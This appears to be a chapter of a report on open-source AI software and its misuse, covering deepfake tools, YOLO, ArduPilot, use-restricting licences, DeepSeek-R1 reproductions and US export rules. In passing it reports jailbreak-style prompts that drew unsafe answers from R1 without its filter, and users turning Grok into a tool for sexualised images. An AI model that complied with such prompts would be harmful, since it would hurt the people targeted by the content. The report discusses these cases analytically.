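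A rival's later growth gives the leader's fear some support. Deep-Live-Cam, a face-swapping project advertised as "uncensored", had 32 forks in May 2024 and 11,131 by about January 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks public code. But Deep-Live-Cam also needs only one photograph and works on live video, so the lack of censorship may have had little to do with its growth.

The leaders could still withhold their own help. The program took some effort to set up, and users went to the project's forums for advice. Moderators banned people who asked for help with pornography, even the consensual kind, because they had no practical way to check consent. One leader acknowledged that users could hide what they were doing. But one of the leaders occasionally saw from crash reports that somebody was making pornography and, though the licence did not require it, used the reports to improve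 the software without banning the person.

The developers also decided how easy the program was to use. One leader wanted to make machine learning as accessible as possible, while a minor contributor believed that the developers kept the program difficult on purpose to deter people with bad intentions. These aims conflict because clearer instructions and better default settings help harassers as well as film students.

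Several members thought that users alone were responsible for misuse. They compared the project to a paint manufacturer or to Photoshop, and said that others would develop the technology anyway. Some argued that spreading deepfakes would protect people by teaching them to distrust video. That distrust might help against a forged political speech, but it does much less for a woman whose face appears in pornography, who may suffer anxiety or lose her job even if viewers know the video is fake. The existence of rival programs is a better argument, but it only shows that closing the project would achieve little, and it does not excuse a leader who overlooks a crash report.

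Widder and colleagues explain that openness lets anyone find faults in code and propose repairs, but helps little when developers object to how their code is used. A face-swapping program can work perfectly on pictures of an unwilling person, leaving no fault to repair, and its developers usually cannot see who is using it. Google, by contrast, supplied the US military with AI for analysing drone footage under a contract, so it knew who the customer was and could decline to renew.

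### What hosting sites can remove

The project did respond to pressure from the companies it relied on. Google had dropped it from search results, and GitHub had required visitors to log in to see its page. To persuade GitHub to lift this requirement, the project's leaders adopted a code of conduct, and one of them worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from old discussions. They complained, with some justification, that a rival project appeared to escape these restrictions even though its page linked directly to a pornographic site.

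Banning a program outright has achieved less. In 2019 GitHub banned copies of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude pictures of women, but the copies kept spreading elsewhere, according to The Daily Dot's *GitHub bans DeepNude apps*. In *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), GitHub promised to distinguish harmful misuse from legitimate general use. In GitHub's public discussion of its policy, the developer of DeepFaceLab, a leading face-swapping program, expected to lose the project's page within three days and talked of finding another host. The developer also warned that driving such projects underground would leave nobody with material to train deepfake detectors.

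DeepFaceLab's page was still online in May 2025. It had been read-only since November 2024, but anyone could copy the code. The campaign group NCOSE counted more than 8,700 copies on GitHub, and Ecosyste.ms counted 13,399 forks of another program, Faceswap, in May 2025. Many of these forks may be unmodified and unused, but the counts also leave out copies on private computers.

MrDeepFakes, the largest site for deepfake pornography, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it and it lost data, according to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*. The site had also run a forum where DeepFaceLab's page sent people for technical help. More than 650,000 users lost access to the videos and the advice, though many soon regrouped on Telegram. DeepFaceLab kept working because it runs on the user's own computer and needs no service provider.

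Many people now use general image generators instead of face-swapping programs. They add a LoRA, a small file that adapts a model to a new subject, such as a particular person. Twenty pictures can be enough to make one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly available model variants for making deepfakes, with nearly 15 million downloads. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

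Those 5,000 models show that people got round the ban, but they are only about a seventh of the 35,000. This comparison is rough because the two counts do not cover exactly the same collection. The ban probably still made many models harder to find. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, cite Civitai's policy as evidence that hosts can act effectively. They analysed 282,154 4chan comments from June to November 2025 and found people sharing 156 LoRAs aimed at 141 famous women, partly through file-sharing services that keep files only briefly.

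The same study suggests that the face-swapping project was right to refuse its help. Medeiros and colleagues studied how newcomers to the forum began creating such images, and linked 56.3% of these changes to "educators", members who post guides, answer questions and solve technical problems. The figure doesn't prove that the educators caused the changes, since the newcomers may have been keen enough to learn anyway, but so much patient teaching probably made some difference. A project that refuses to teach makes misuse more difficult, at least until someone on another forum offers to teach instead.

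GitHub can remove many copies of a program at once when it has a legal reason. In November 2026 it received a takedown notice about four files in Wand-Enhancer, a program that unlocked the paid features of a gaming app. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* reports that GitHub applied the notice to every linked fork, which affected more than 100,000 repositories. A woman shown in a deepfake could not ordinarily send such a notice about the face-swapping software, because she doesn't own the code and its authors have given everyone permission to copy it. GitHub could still remove all the linked forks under its own rules. New uploads and copies on other sites would remain available, and Wand-Enhancer's developer is already directing users to an alternative.

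Hosts also differ in how much they check. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the watchdog AI Forensics had tested nine of the most popular image tools on Hugging Face, and that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. These tools ran on Hugging Face's website, so the company could switch them off without tracking down copies.

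American law mostly punishes the people who make or share the images. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found only five that explicitly target technology companies or developers. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used to make deepfakes, if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards in place". If a court applied that rule to a free program, a filter might count in the developer's favour even if a skilled user could delete it. The leaders of the face-swapping project would then have a reason they lacked in 2022 to include such a filter.

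### YOLO continued without its creator

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is an object detector that passes the whole picture through a neural network once. The network predicts where the objects are and what they are at the same time. Older detectors examined many parts of a picture separately. Using a single pass made YOLO fast enough for live video. A detector like this can count the flowers in an orchard or follow people through a city.

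Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, created the first three versions of YOLO with help from an adviser, Ali Farhadi. Clark (2020) recalled in *Import AI 196* that when Redmon released the third version in 2018, he predicted that advertising companies and the military would use it widely. In February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because its military uses and the privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore". He announced this during an argument about whether researchers should have to describe the social effects of their work, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). *Code No Evil* reported that Redmon thought the field had "almost no upside and enormous downside risk".

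YOLOv4 appeared two months later. Its lead author, Alexey Bochkovskiy, did not need Redmon's permission, and Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) reported relief among computer vision researchers. Asked about the new version, Redmon replied, "doesn't matter what I think!" In June, the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5 without publishing a paper. Clark's *Import AI 201* (2020) described the quarrel over the name that followed.

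Nobody has controlled the name since. The Chinese delivery company Meituan published YOLOv6 in 2022, and researchers at Tsinghua University published YOLOv10 in 2024. The encyclopedia article *You Only Look Once* lists versions up to YOLOv12 in 2025 and notes that those after the third have no official connection with the original authors. YOLOv13 followed that summer. Ultralytics, which also made YOLOv8 and YOLO11, then skipped ahead to YOLO26. The versions are numbered as if they were a single product with a single owner, but they come from several unrelated groups, each of which controls only its own releases.

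Of the YOLO developers, Ultralytics has the most commercial control over its versions. It publishes its code under a licence related to the GPL that also requires companies to share their source code if they offer a modified version as an online service. Companies that want to keep their code secret can buy a different licence. A maker of surveillance cameras can therefore use the software if it either publishes its own code or pays. These terms protect Ultralytics's income and encourage sharing, but they would not address Redmon's objections.

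Redmon could hardly have prevented this by choosing a stricter licence in 2016. Copyright protects code but not the method behind it, and Redmon had described the method in published papers. He wrote the original YOLO in C, while Ultralytics wrote YOLOv5 with PyTorch. A licence forbidding military use might have slowed people who wanted to reuse Redmon's files, but it would not have bound those who read the papers and wrote their own code.

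Some researchers thought Redmon should have stayed because the field needed people with such scruples, according to The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. But staying would not have given Redmon any say over how the military used the code, and by leaving, Redmon at least stopped adding to it. Others quickly produced a fourth version, which is good evidence that one person's withdrawal did not stop the work, though nobody can know what a fourth version by Redmon would have added.

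### ArduPilot's rule against weapons

ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot program for drones and other vehicles, which hobbyists began developing almost twenty years ago. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used it in an attack on air bases deep inside Russia, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Lawfare found no support for reports that the drones were fully autonomous. Published footage suggests that ArduPilot flew the drones to locations people had chosen in advance, where they could wait for orders or continue to the next location.

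The project had opposed this kind of use for years. ArduPilot's (2018) code of conduct forbids development team members from knowingly supporting the weaponisation of systems that run the software. They may not alter the code for that purpose, or design, test or use such weapons, even outside the project. Maintainers can reject code and ban people who break the rule. By early 2026 ArduPilot had extended the rule to AI coding assistants, which must never generate code that supports weaponisation.

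The rule governs who may work on the project and what they may contribute, but not how the software is used, because ArduPilot's licence is also the GPL. The attackers did not need the maintainers to add anything, since the program already flies aircraft to a chosen location, as it does for a farmer surveying a field. The developers could remove code for releasing a bomb, but they could not remove navigation, because the autopilot would not work without it.

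Like the face-swapping project, ArduPilot refuses to help. When somebody asked on its forum how well the software resisted electronic jamming in Ukraine, in a thread titled *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW*, a project member replied that the project would not discuss military matters. Another person had already given a partial answer in general terms, saying that jamming mostly affects the hardware. The person who asked doubted that the Russians would "struggle with the moral dilemma" of using ArduPilot. An army with its own engineers also needs a forum's advice far less than a teenager trying to install a face-swapping program does.

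ArduPilot's developers seem to differ on military use. In an earlier forum thread, one called it regrettable. After the June attack, Chris Anderson, one of the founders, remarked that the software had started in a basement and called the news "crazy". Another founder, Jason Short, wrote, "I just wanted to make flying robots" (Roth, 2025, *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes*). Many people who would dislike a missile maker using their code may think that a country under invasion should be free to defend itself with it, but a licence that banned all weapons would prohibit both uses.

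### Licences that forbid harmful uses

An author could write such limits into the licence, but the code would no longer be open source in the usual sense. Under the Open Source Definition, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains, a licence may not exclude any person, group or field of activity, such as business or genetic research. One purpose of the rule is to let companies use the code without first arguing about whether their business is acceptable.

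The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, opposes even a ban on using software for torture. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) summarises its reasoning. The foundation doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Even if someone could, it argues, other authors would want to prohibit other things, such as war or meat production, and people, unable to comply with all the resulting licences, would buy proprietary software instead.

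This argument is serious when people assemble software from many parts. If each of the product-manual chatbot's ninety-five libraries had its own list of forbidden uses, the company would need to read every list, decide what words like "harm" meant in each, and check again whenever an update added a library. A single transitive dependency might bar a hospital or a slaughterhouse from using the software. People who wanted to use the software for torture would probably not read the lists.

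Authors could sometimes enforce such limits. American courts have enforced other conditions in open-source licences, and a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect may well obey a clause that an anonymous 4chan user would ignore. Limits on use are therefore more likely to restrain the surveillance firms that worried Redmon than people making deepfakes in private. But the author would have to discover the forbidden use and pay for the lawsuit, which would be hard for a volunteer.

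Responsible AI licences, often called RAIL, apply this idea mainly to trained models. They let people use, change and share a model, but forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same limits. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar licence the same year. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids, among other things, using the model to harass people or to give medical advice. Such restrictions can easily cover more than obvious abuse, since a doctor might have a good reason to build a tool that gives medical advice.

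The licence's ban on harassment did not stop people from turning Stable Diffusion and similar models into thousands of deepfake generators. Even if the licence gave Stable Diffusion's makers grounds to sue, they would first have had to identify the uploaders, many of whom used pseudonyms. A hosting site can enforce the same clause much faster by removing the file.

The limits can work only if people downstream know about them. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often such limits disappear, which they call "license drift". They searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models, then checked that the code ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 repositories. They then compared the licence of each model with that of each repository using it to see whether the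 terms conflicted.

They found conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links, or 35.5%. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for AI, often with limits on use, while the application had a permissive licence such as MIT, which has no such limits. Only 0.4% of the applications that used a model with an AI licence kept such a licence. The share was higher for limits on commercial use, at 6.7%.

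The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules behind a European Commission licensing tool to the same links, only 3.2% conflicted, because those rules do not account for the limits in AI licences. Under their own stricter rules, an application should include the model's terms even if the application's code has a different licence. But many programs contain only a model's name and download the file from Hugging Face when they run. A developer may be right to put an MIT licence on the code of such a program, and the model's licence still applies to anyone who downloads the model.

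The study therefore measures how often licences omit the limits, not how often anyone breaks them. The omissions are still a problem, because a programmer who finds the application on GitHub and reads only its MIT licence will think that every use is allowed. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts, so most of them look like paperwork mistakes that developers could correct. Correcting them would tell honest users about the limits but wouldn't stop people who are willing to ignore them.

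Changing the licence is harder to defend when developers publish a new version of the model itself, because they are passing on the restricted material. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced which of about two million models on Hugging Face were derived from others. Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts some uses, including sexual chatbots. When developers released descendants of these models under a different licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such limits. The study concludes that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of a lawsuit.

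One member of the face-swapping project pointed out that a company can control how its model is used by keeping it on its own servers. The company can then filter every picture and block individual customers, and users cannot delete the filter. But the public cannot inspect or fork the code, and these controls work only if the company uses them. In December 2025 people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make thousands of sexualised images of women and children. On 9 January X limited the chatbot on its site to paying subscribers, but journalists found that anyone could still make the images for free through Grok's own website and app.

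## Training reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1: a method spread through public code

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, let anyone download the weights of its new model, R1, and so gave up much of its control over how people used it. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the company's paper on the model, reports tests using prompts designed to trick R1 into answering dangerous questions. R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without DeepSeek's filter and 4.3% of the time with it. People who download the weights do not get the filter, though DeepSeek advises them to build something similar.

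The weights let people run R1, but they also needed a method to train their own reasoning models. Within days, programmers were reproducing parts of DeepSeek's method with public libraries.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 under the permissive MIT licence. It also released the weights of R1-Zero, an earlier version that had learned to reason purely by trial and error, and of six smaller models trained on R1's answers. The paper described the training method, and a later, longer version added the main settings, the number of training questions in each subject and the cost.

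DeepSeek did not release the training code or the questions themselves. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, which announced a project to reproduce R1, listed other gaps, including how DeepSeek had chosen its data and which settings worked best for models of different sizes. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* concluded that R1 did not meet the initiative's definition of open-source AI. The definition requires the code used to process the data and train the model, which the contributor called the "secret sauce".

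### How GRPO works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had published in 2024.

The model first writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used sixteen. A program then scores each one. In mathematics an answer gets 1 if its final result matches the known solution and 0 if it does not, and R1-Zero could also earn points for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Next, the program compares each score with the rest of the group:

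advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Finally, training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first answer were right, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer would then have an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If all four answers have the same score, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

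Two further parts of the formula keep the training stable. One limits how much the model can gain from a large change in the probability of an answer. The other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with sixteen answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. During training, its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

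An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well an answer will score. That model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. When Guo and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantages were therefore that it needed less computation and was easier to set up, which matters a good deal when outsiders try to reproduce a method from a paper.

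### Three reproductions

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which was online by 24 January, was the first well-known reproduction. In March, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published a fuller system, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face completed the first stage of its project, *Open R1*, in May. All three projects started from a version of Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba had released for download.

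| Project | Library | Base model | Cost or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | verl | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | less than $30 | learned two arithmetic tasks |
| DAPO | verl | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run on the same model | 50% on AIME 2024 |
| Open R1, first stage | TRL | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | training commands written for eight Nvidia H100 chips | 52.7% on AIME 2024 |

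One of TinyZero's tasks was the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 6, for example, a player can make 24 as (6 ÷ 2) × (3 + 5). The *TinyZero* project page reports that the model learned to check its work and search for other solutions. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* treated TinyZero as a copy of R1, but Pan had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". Being good at Countdown does not make a model a substitute for R1, which can also write competition-level programs and answer graduate-level science questions.

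DAPO is much better evidence that outsiders could fill the gaps DeepSeek had left. It modifies GRPO in several ways, and its code and training questions are public. One change, dynamic sampling, leaves out groups in which every answer has the same score and draws other questions instead. DAPO reached 50% on the AIME, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same base model. The difference is only about one problem in thirty, but matching DeepSeek in half the training steps was already an achievement.

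Hugging Face's more ambitious project, Open R1, aimed to copy DeepSeek's smaller models first, then the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the whole process from base model to finished product. The project's page marks only the first stage as complete. For that stage, the project trained a small Qwen model to imitate 350,000 solutions written by R1. The model scored 52.7% on the AIME, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent model, and 89.0% on another mathematics test, compared with 93.5%. This was a useful check on DeepSeek's claims about its smaller models. But the result is weak evidence of whether outsiders could have trained R1, because Hugging Face needed the finished R1 to write the solutions.

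### What the shared libraries supplied

Training a model with GRPO involves generating thousands of long answers, scoring them, updating the weights and repeating with the updated model, usually across many chips. Two public libraries, verl from ByteDance and TRL from Hugging Face, manage this cycle. A programmer still has to provide a base model, a set of questions and a way of scoring the answers, but not the code that connects them.

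These libraries also depend on others. TinyZero's installation instructions include vLLM, the library for running models, and Open R1 uses vLLM to generate answers during training. DeepSeek also used it to train R1. People who improved vLLM to make chatbots respond faster also helped speed up the training of reasoning models in several countries, whether or not they wanted to. Relying on vLLM also brought the usual version problems. Hugging Face warned Open R1's users to install exactly version 2.6.0 of PyTorch, because their copy of vLLM would work only with that version.

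Open-source libraries supported R1's training method soon after its release. An early Chinese guide to reproducing R1-Zero, Volcengine's *动手复现 DeepSeek-R1-Zero 顿悟时刻*, noted that verl already supported GRPO, while TRL supported it only in unfinished development code. The guide listed several other reproductions, including one that used 8,000 mathematics problems. TinyZero appeared within days largely because verl already existed. Without it, Pan and colleagues would have had to write or adapt a training system first, which might have taken a small university team weeks or months.

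ByteDance could not choose who would benefit from verl, but it benefited too. Its researchers used verl for DAPO, and a month later *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported still better results from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. VAPO is based on PPO and restores the second model that GRPO had removed, so GRPO was a convenient way to train a reasoning model but evidently not the only one. Even if a government had somehow kept the GRPO code off the internet, developers could still have used PPO through public libraries.

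Work on these methods has continued. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, from October 2026, cites DAPO and proposes another way of teaching models to reason. Huawei released its large model openPangu-2.0-Pro in 2026 in much the same way as DeepSeek released R1. It published the weights, the code for running the model and a technical report, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). Developers can use or adapt the model, but anyone who wants to repeat the training has to reconstruct it from the report, as Hugging Face tried to do with R1.

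### How much of the ability came from the code

These reproductions don't necessarily show that public code spread the ability to reason, because GRPO can reward a correct answer only if the model writes one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This is about 93% for a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time, but 1.6% for one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. In the second case, nearly every group of sixteen would contain only wrong answers, from which the model would learn nothing.

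A base model must therefore already solve some of the problems some of the time, which explains why the same code can work well with one base model and fail with another. Learning from easier problems may later enable the model to solve harder ones, so the calculation does not prove that reinforcement learning only improves existing skills.

Guo and colleagues also attribute much of the result to the base model. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and could already produce plausible solutions for the later training to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which raised the possibility that R1-Zero was repeating reasoning learned from another company's system.

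To test this, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first of the new reasoning models. The Qwen model then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version, so the training clearly helped a model that could not have been pretrained on o1's answers. But after a similar number of steps, R1-Zero, which started from a far larger base model, scored 77.9%. The base model probably accounts for much of the gap, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

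R1's weights were also more useful to a small developer than its training method. DeepSeek trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. Another copy, trained on 800,000 examples produced largely with R1's help, scored 72.6%. Even a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples scored 55.5%. Anyone could repeat this training on examples with ordinary software, because R1's weights were public and developers could use them to generate as many solutions as their chips allowed.

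Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI capabilities, found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. It links the change to reasoning models and to a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning at the leading companies. R1 came out nine months after the acceleration began, so neither its weights nor the code that followed could have started it. However, the best score reflects only the leading model at the time, and public code would probably matter more for developers trying to catch up.

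The code saved work for people who already had the other ingredients. By early 2025 they could download a capable base model from Alibaba, solutions written by R1 and, after DAPO, a prepared set of training questions, but they still had to supply the computing power. R1-Zero's training occupied 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to roughly $202,000, and DeepSeek puts the total for R1 at $294,000. These sums exclude the earlier experiments on smaller models and the much larger cost of the base model, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). TinyZero's $30 likewise excludes what Alibaba had spent on Qwen.

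### Better methods and more chips

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) seems at first to support both sides of the argument about code and computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had driven recent growth in model capabilities more than increased computing power had. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Yet he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

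The two statements are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a laboratory tests a hundred variations on GRPO and finds one that halves the cost of training. If it publishes the code, everyone else gets the improvement without paying for the ninety-nine failures. A competitor with a tenth of the chips can use that code to catch up with the published work, but it can test only ten variations in the same time, so it is less likely to find the next improvement.

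Some of Kaplan's figures suggest how valuable the methods can be. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article. The later training, which verl and TRL make easier, probably explains much of the difference, though some may also come from the extra computing that o1 uses on each problem.

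Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training that needs 600 chips this year would need 100 next year and about 17 the year after. A small developer benefits only if the improved methods reach it, and companies do not publish all of them. When the evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the stated purpose was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its unpublished methods would help competitors. Public code libraries contain only what someone was willing to share or what outsiders have worked out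 for themselves.

### DeepSeek's code for Huawei chips

Software can also affect how much a developer gets from its chips. This matters especially in China, where American export rules keep companies from buying Nvidia's best products and many use Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Developers had long written the software for running large models around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so users of Huawei's chips had to spend considerable time adapting it, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Huawei's engineers adapted CANN, the company's equivalent of CUDA, to DeepSeek's V4 model in time for the model's release, the South China Morning Post reported.

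DeepSeek has now published much of that work. It first released DeepInfer, the system that runs its models for customers, on 20 October 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added its production code for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, half began to receive an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the text then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

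DeepSeek published these figures itself, and they cover only two hours. Most of the input was also cached, meaning the system had processed it before and could reuse the results, so a company whose customers send mostly new documents would probably see slower responses. Still, the figures come from chips handling substantial traffic from real users, which makes them more informative than a laboratory demonstration.

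If a Chinese company owns 1,000 Ascend chips and its software reaches 40% of their maximum speed, using DeepSeek's code to raise that to 60% would let it do work that previously required 1,500 chips. These percentages are invented, but they show how free code can partly make up for chips a company cannot buy. Better software does not remove the need to wait for more chips, however. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to lower the price of its V4-Pro model later in the year, as Huawei made more Ascend 950s.

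Code for running models may also help with training. GRPO requires the model to write an enormous number of answers, which DeepInfer is designed to do quickly. A developer would still need to connect it to a training library and update the weights on the same kind of chip. Chinese researchers have already done this sort of training on an older generation of Huawei chips. OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance* reports that a team including Huawei completed the post-training of V4-Pro, the stage that usually includes reinforcement learning, on Ascend 910C chips. Huawei had also pretrained openPangu-2.0-Pro entirely on its 910B chips. Neither result shows how the cost compares with using Nvidia's hardware.

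According to Lian's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), DeepSeek wrote on its public WeChat account that it hoped to help more teams use Chinese chips. But DeepInfer's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the code, and the system also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so an American competitor may adopt the same improvements. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that a shortage of chips probably encouraged many of the innovations that Chinese developers later published. If so, the hardware restrictions helped produce some of the software that now makes them less effective, though Chinese developers would have had reasons to save money even with plenty of Nvidia chips.

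## US export rules and software that anyone can download

American export rules keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but not from downloading PyTorch or vLLM. The rules also cover software, but they exclude software that its owner has made public, which includes most open-source libraries.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. With some exclusions, these rules apply to everything in the United States and to everything of American origin wherever it is, according to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Not every item under the rules needs an export licence, which is government permission to send it abroad and is separate from a library's open-source licence. The bureau keeps a control list of sensitive items. Anything else under the rules is called EAR99, and exporters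 can usually send it abroad without a licence unless the country is under embargo or the rules prohibit the recipient or the use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long treated offering software for download outside the United States as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. On that view, an American who posts code on GitHub exports it to nearly every country at once. The exclusion for published software makes this lawful without a licence, whatever the code does.

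### When software counts as published

The legal test is in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations. Unclassified software counts as published once its owner has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Published software is outside the export regulations even if the control list describes it, so the owner can post it without asking permission.

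Software can count as published even if it is available only by subscription, as long as anyone who pays can subscribe. An ordinary commercial program does not count, because its buyers may not pass on copies. Software in LiteLLM's private registry does not count either, because only customers with a password can use the registry. The export rules therefore cover a security fix there during the embargo, until the day the company publishes it, although few customers would need a licence in the meantime. Licences such as BLOOM's are harder to classify, because they require each recipient to accept the same limits on use, which may or may not be a restriction on dissemination.

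Code from basic research is not subject to the export rules, even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish it. If they decide to keep it proprietary, the rules apply. A company that keeps its code private for fear of misuse therefore takes on export obligations that it could have avoided by publishing the code.

### The control on software for satellite images

On 6 January 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first export control explicitly for a kind of AI software with both civilian and military uses, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020). The control covered programs for training a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in geospatial images. Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada.

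The control was very narrow. A program had to be specially designed for this purpose and have all four features listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022):

1. a graphical interface in which users pick out examples of an object, and of things that are not the object;
2. a step that evens out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the positive examples;
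3. training of a deep convolutional neural network, a common type for image recognition, on the examples;
4. use of the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its "rotational pattern".

If a developer had replaced the graphical interface with a text file of coordinates, the control would not have covered the program, even if it trained the same network. The control did not cover YOLO or PyTorch either, because they were not specially designed for geospatial images. Its wording was also unclear because the regulations do not define "geospatial". Akin Gump pointed out that some readers might take the term to include the sensors on a car or a panoramic video from a phone.

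Suppose that in March 2021 a German mapping firm wants a program with all four features, written by an American company. The company needs an export licence to sell the firm a private copy. It also needs one to show the source code to a German engineer who works in its American office on a visa, even if that engineer wrote the program.

If the company instead posts the same source code on a public page and lets everyone share it, the code counts as published and the company needs neither licence. Anyone can then download it, including the German firm or a foreign army. The company could also keep the code private and let the firm use the program on an American server. The bureau has historically not treated that as an export, as long as the customer cannot download the software.

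The control has very probably lapsed. The bureau imposed it under a temporary procedure that limits a control to one year, with two one-year extensions allowed if the government proposes the same control to other countries. The United States proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The second extension ran to 6 January 2023. Any further extension required a senior official to find it in the national interest, and the bureau had to publish that decision.

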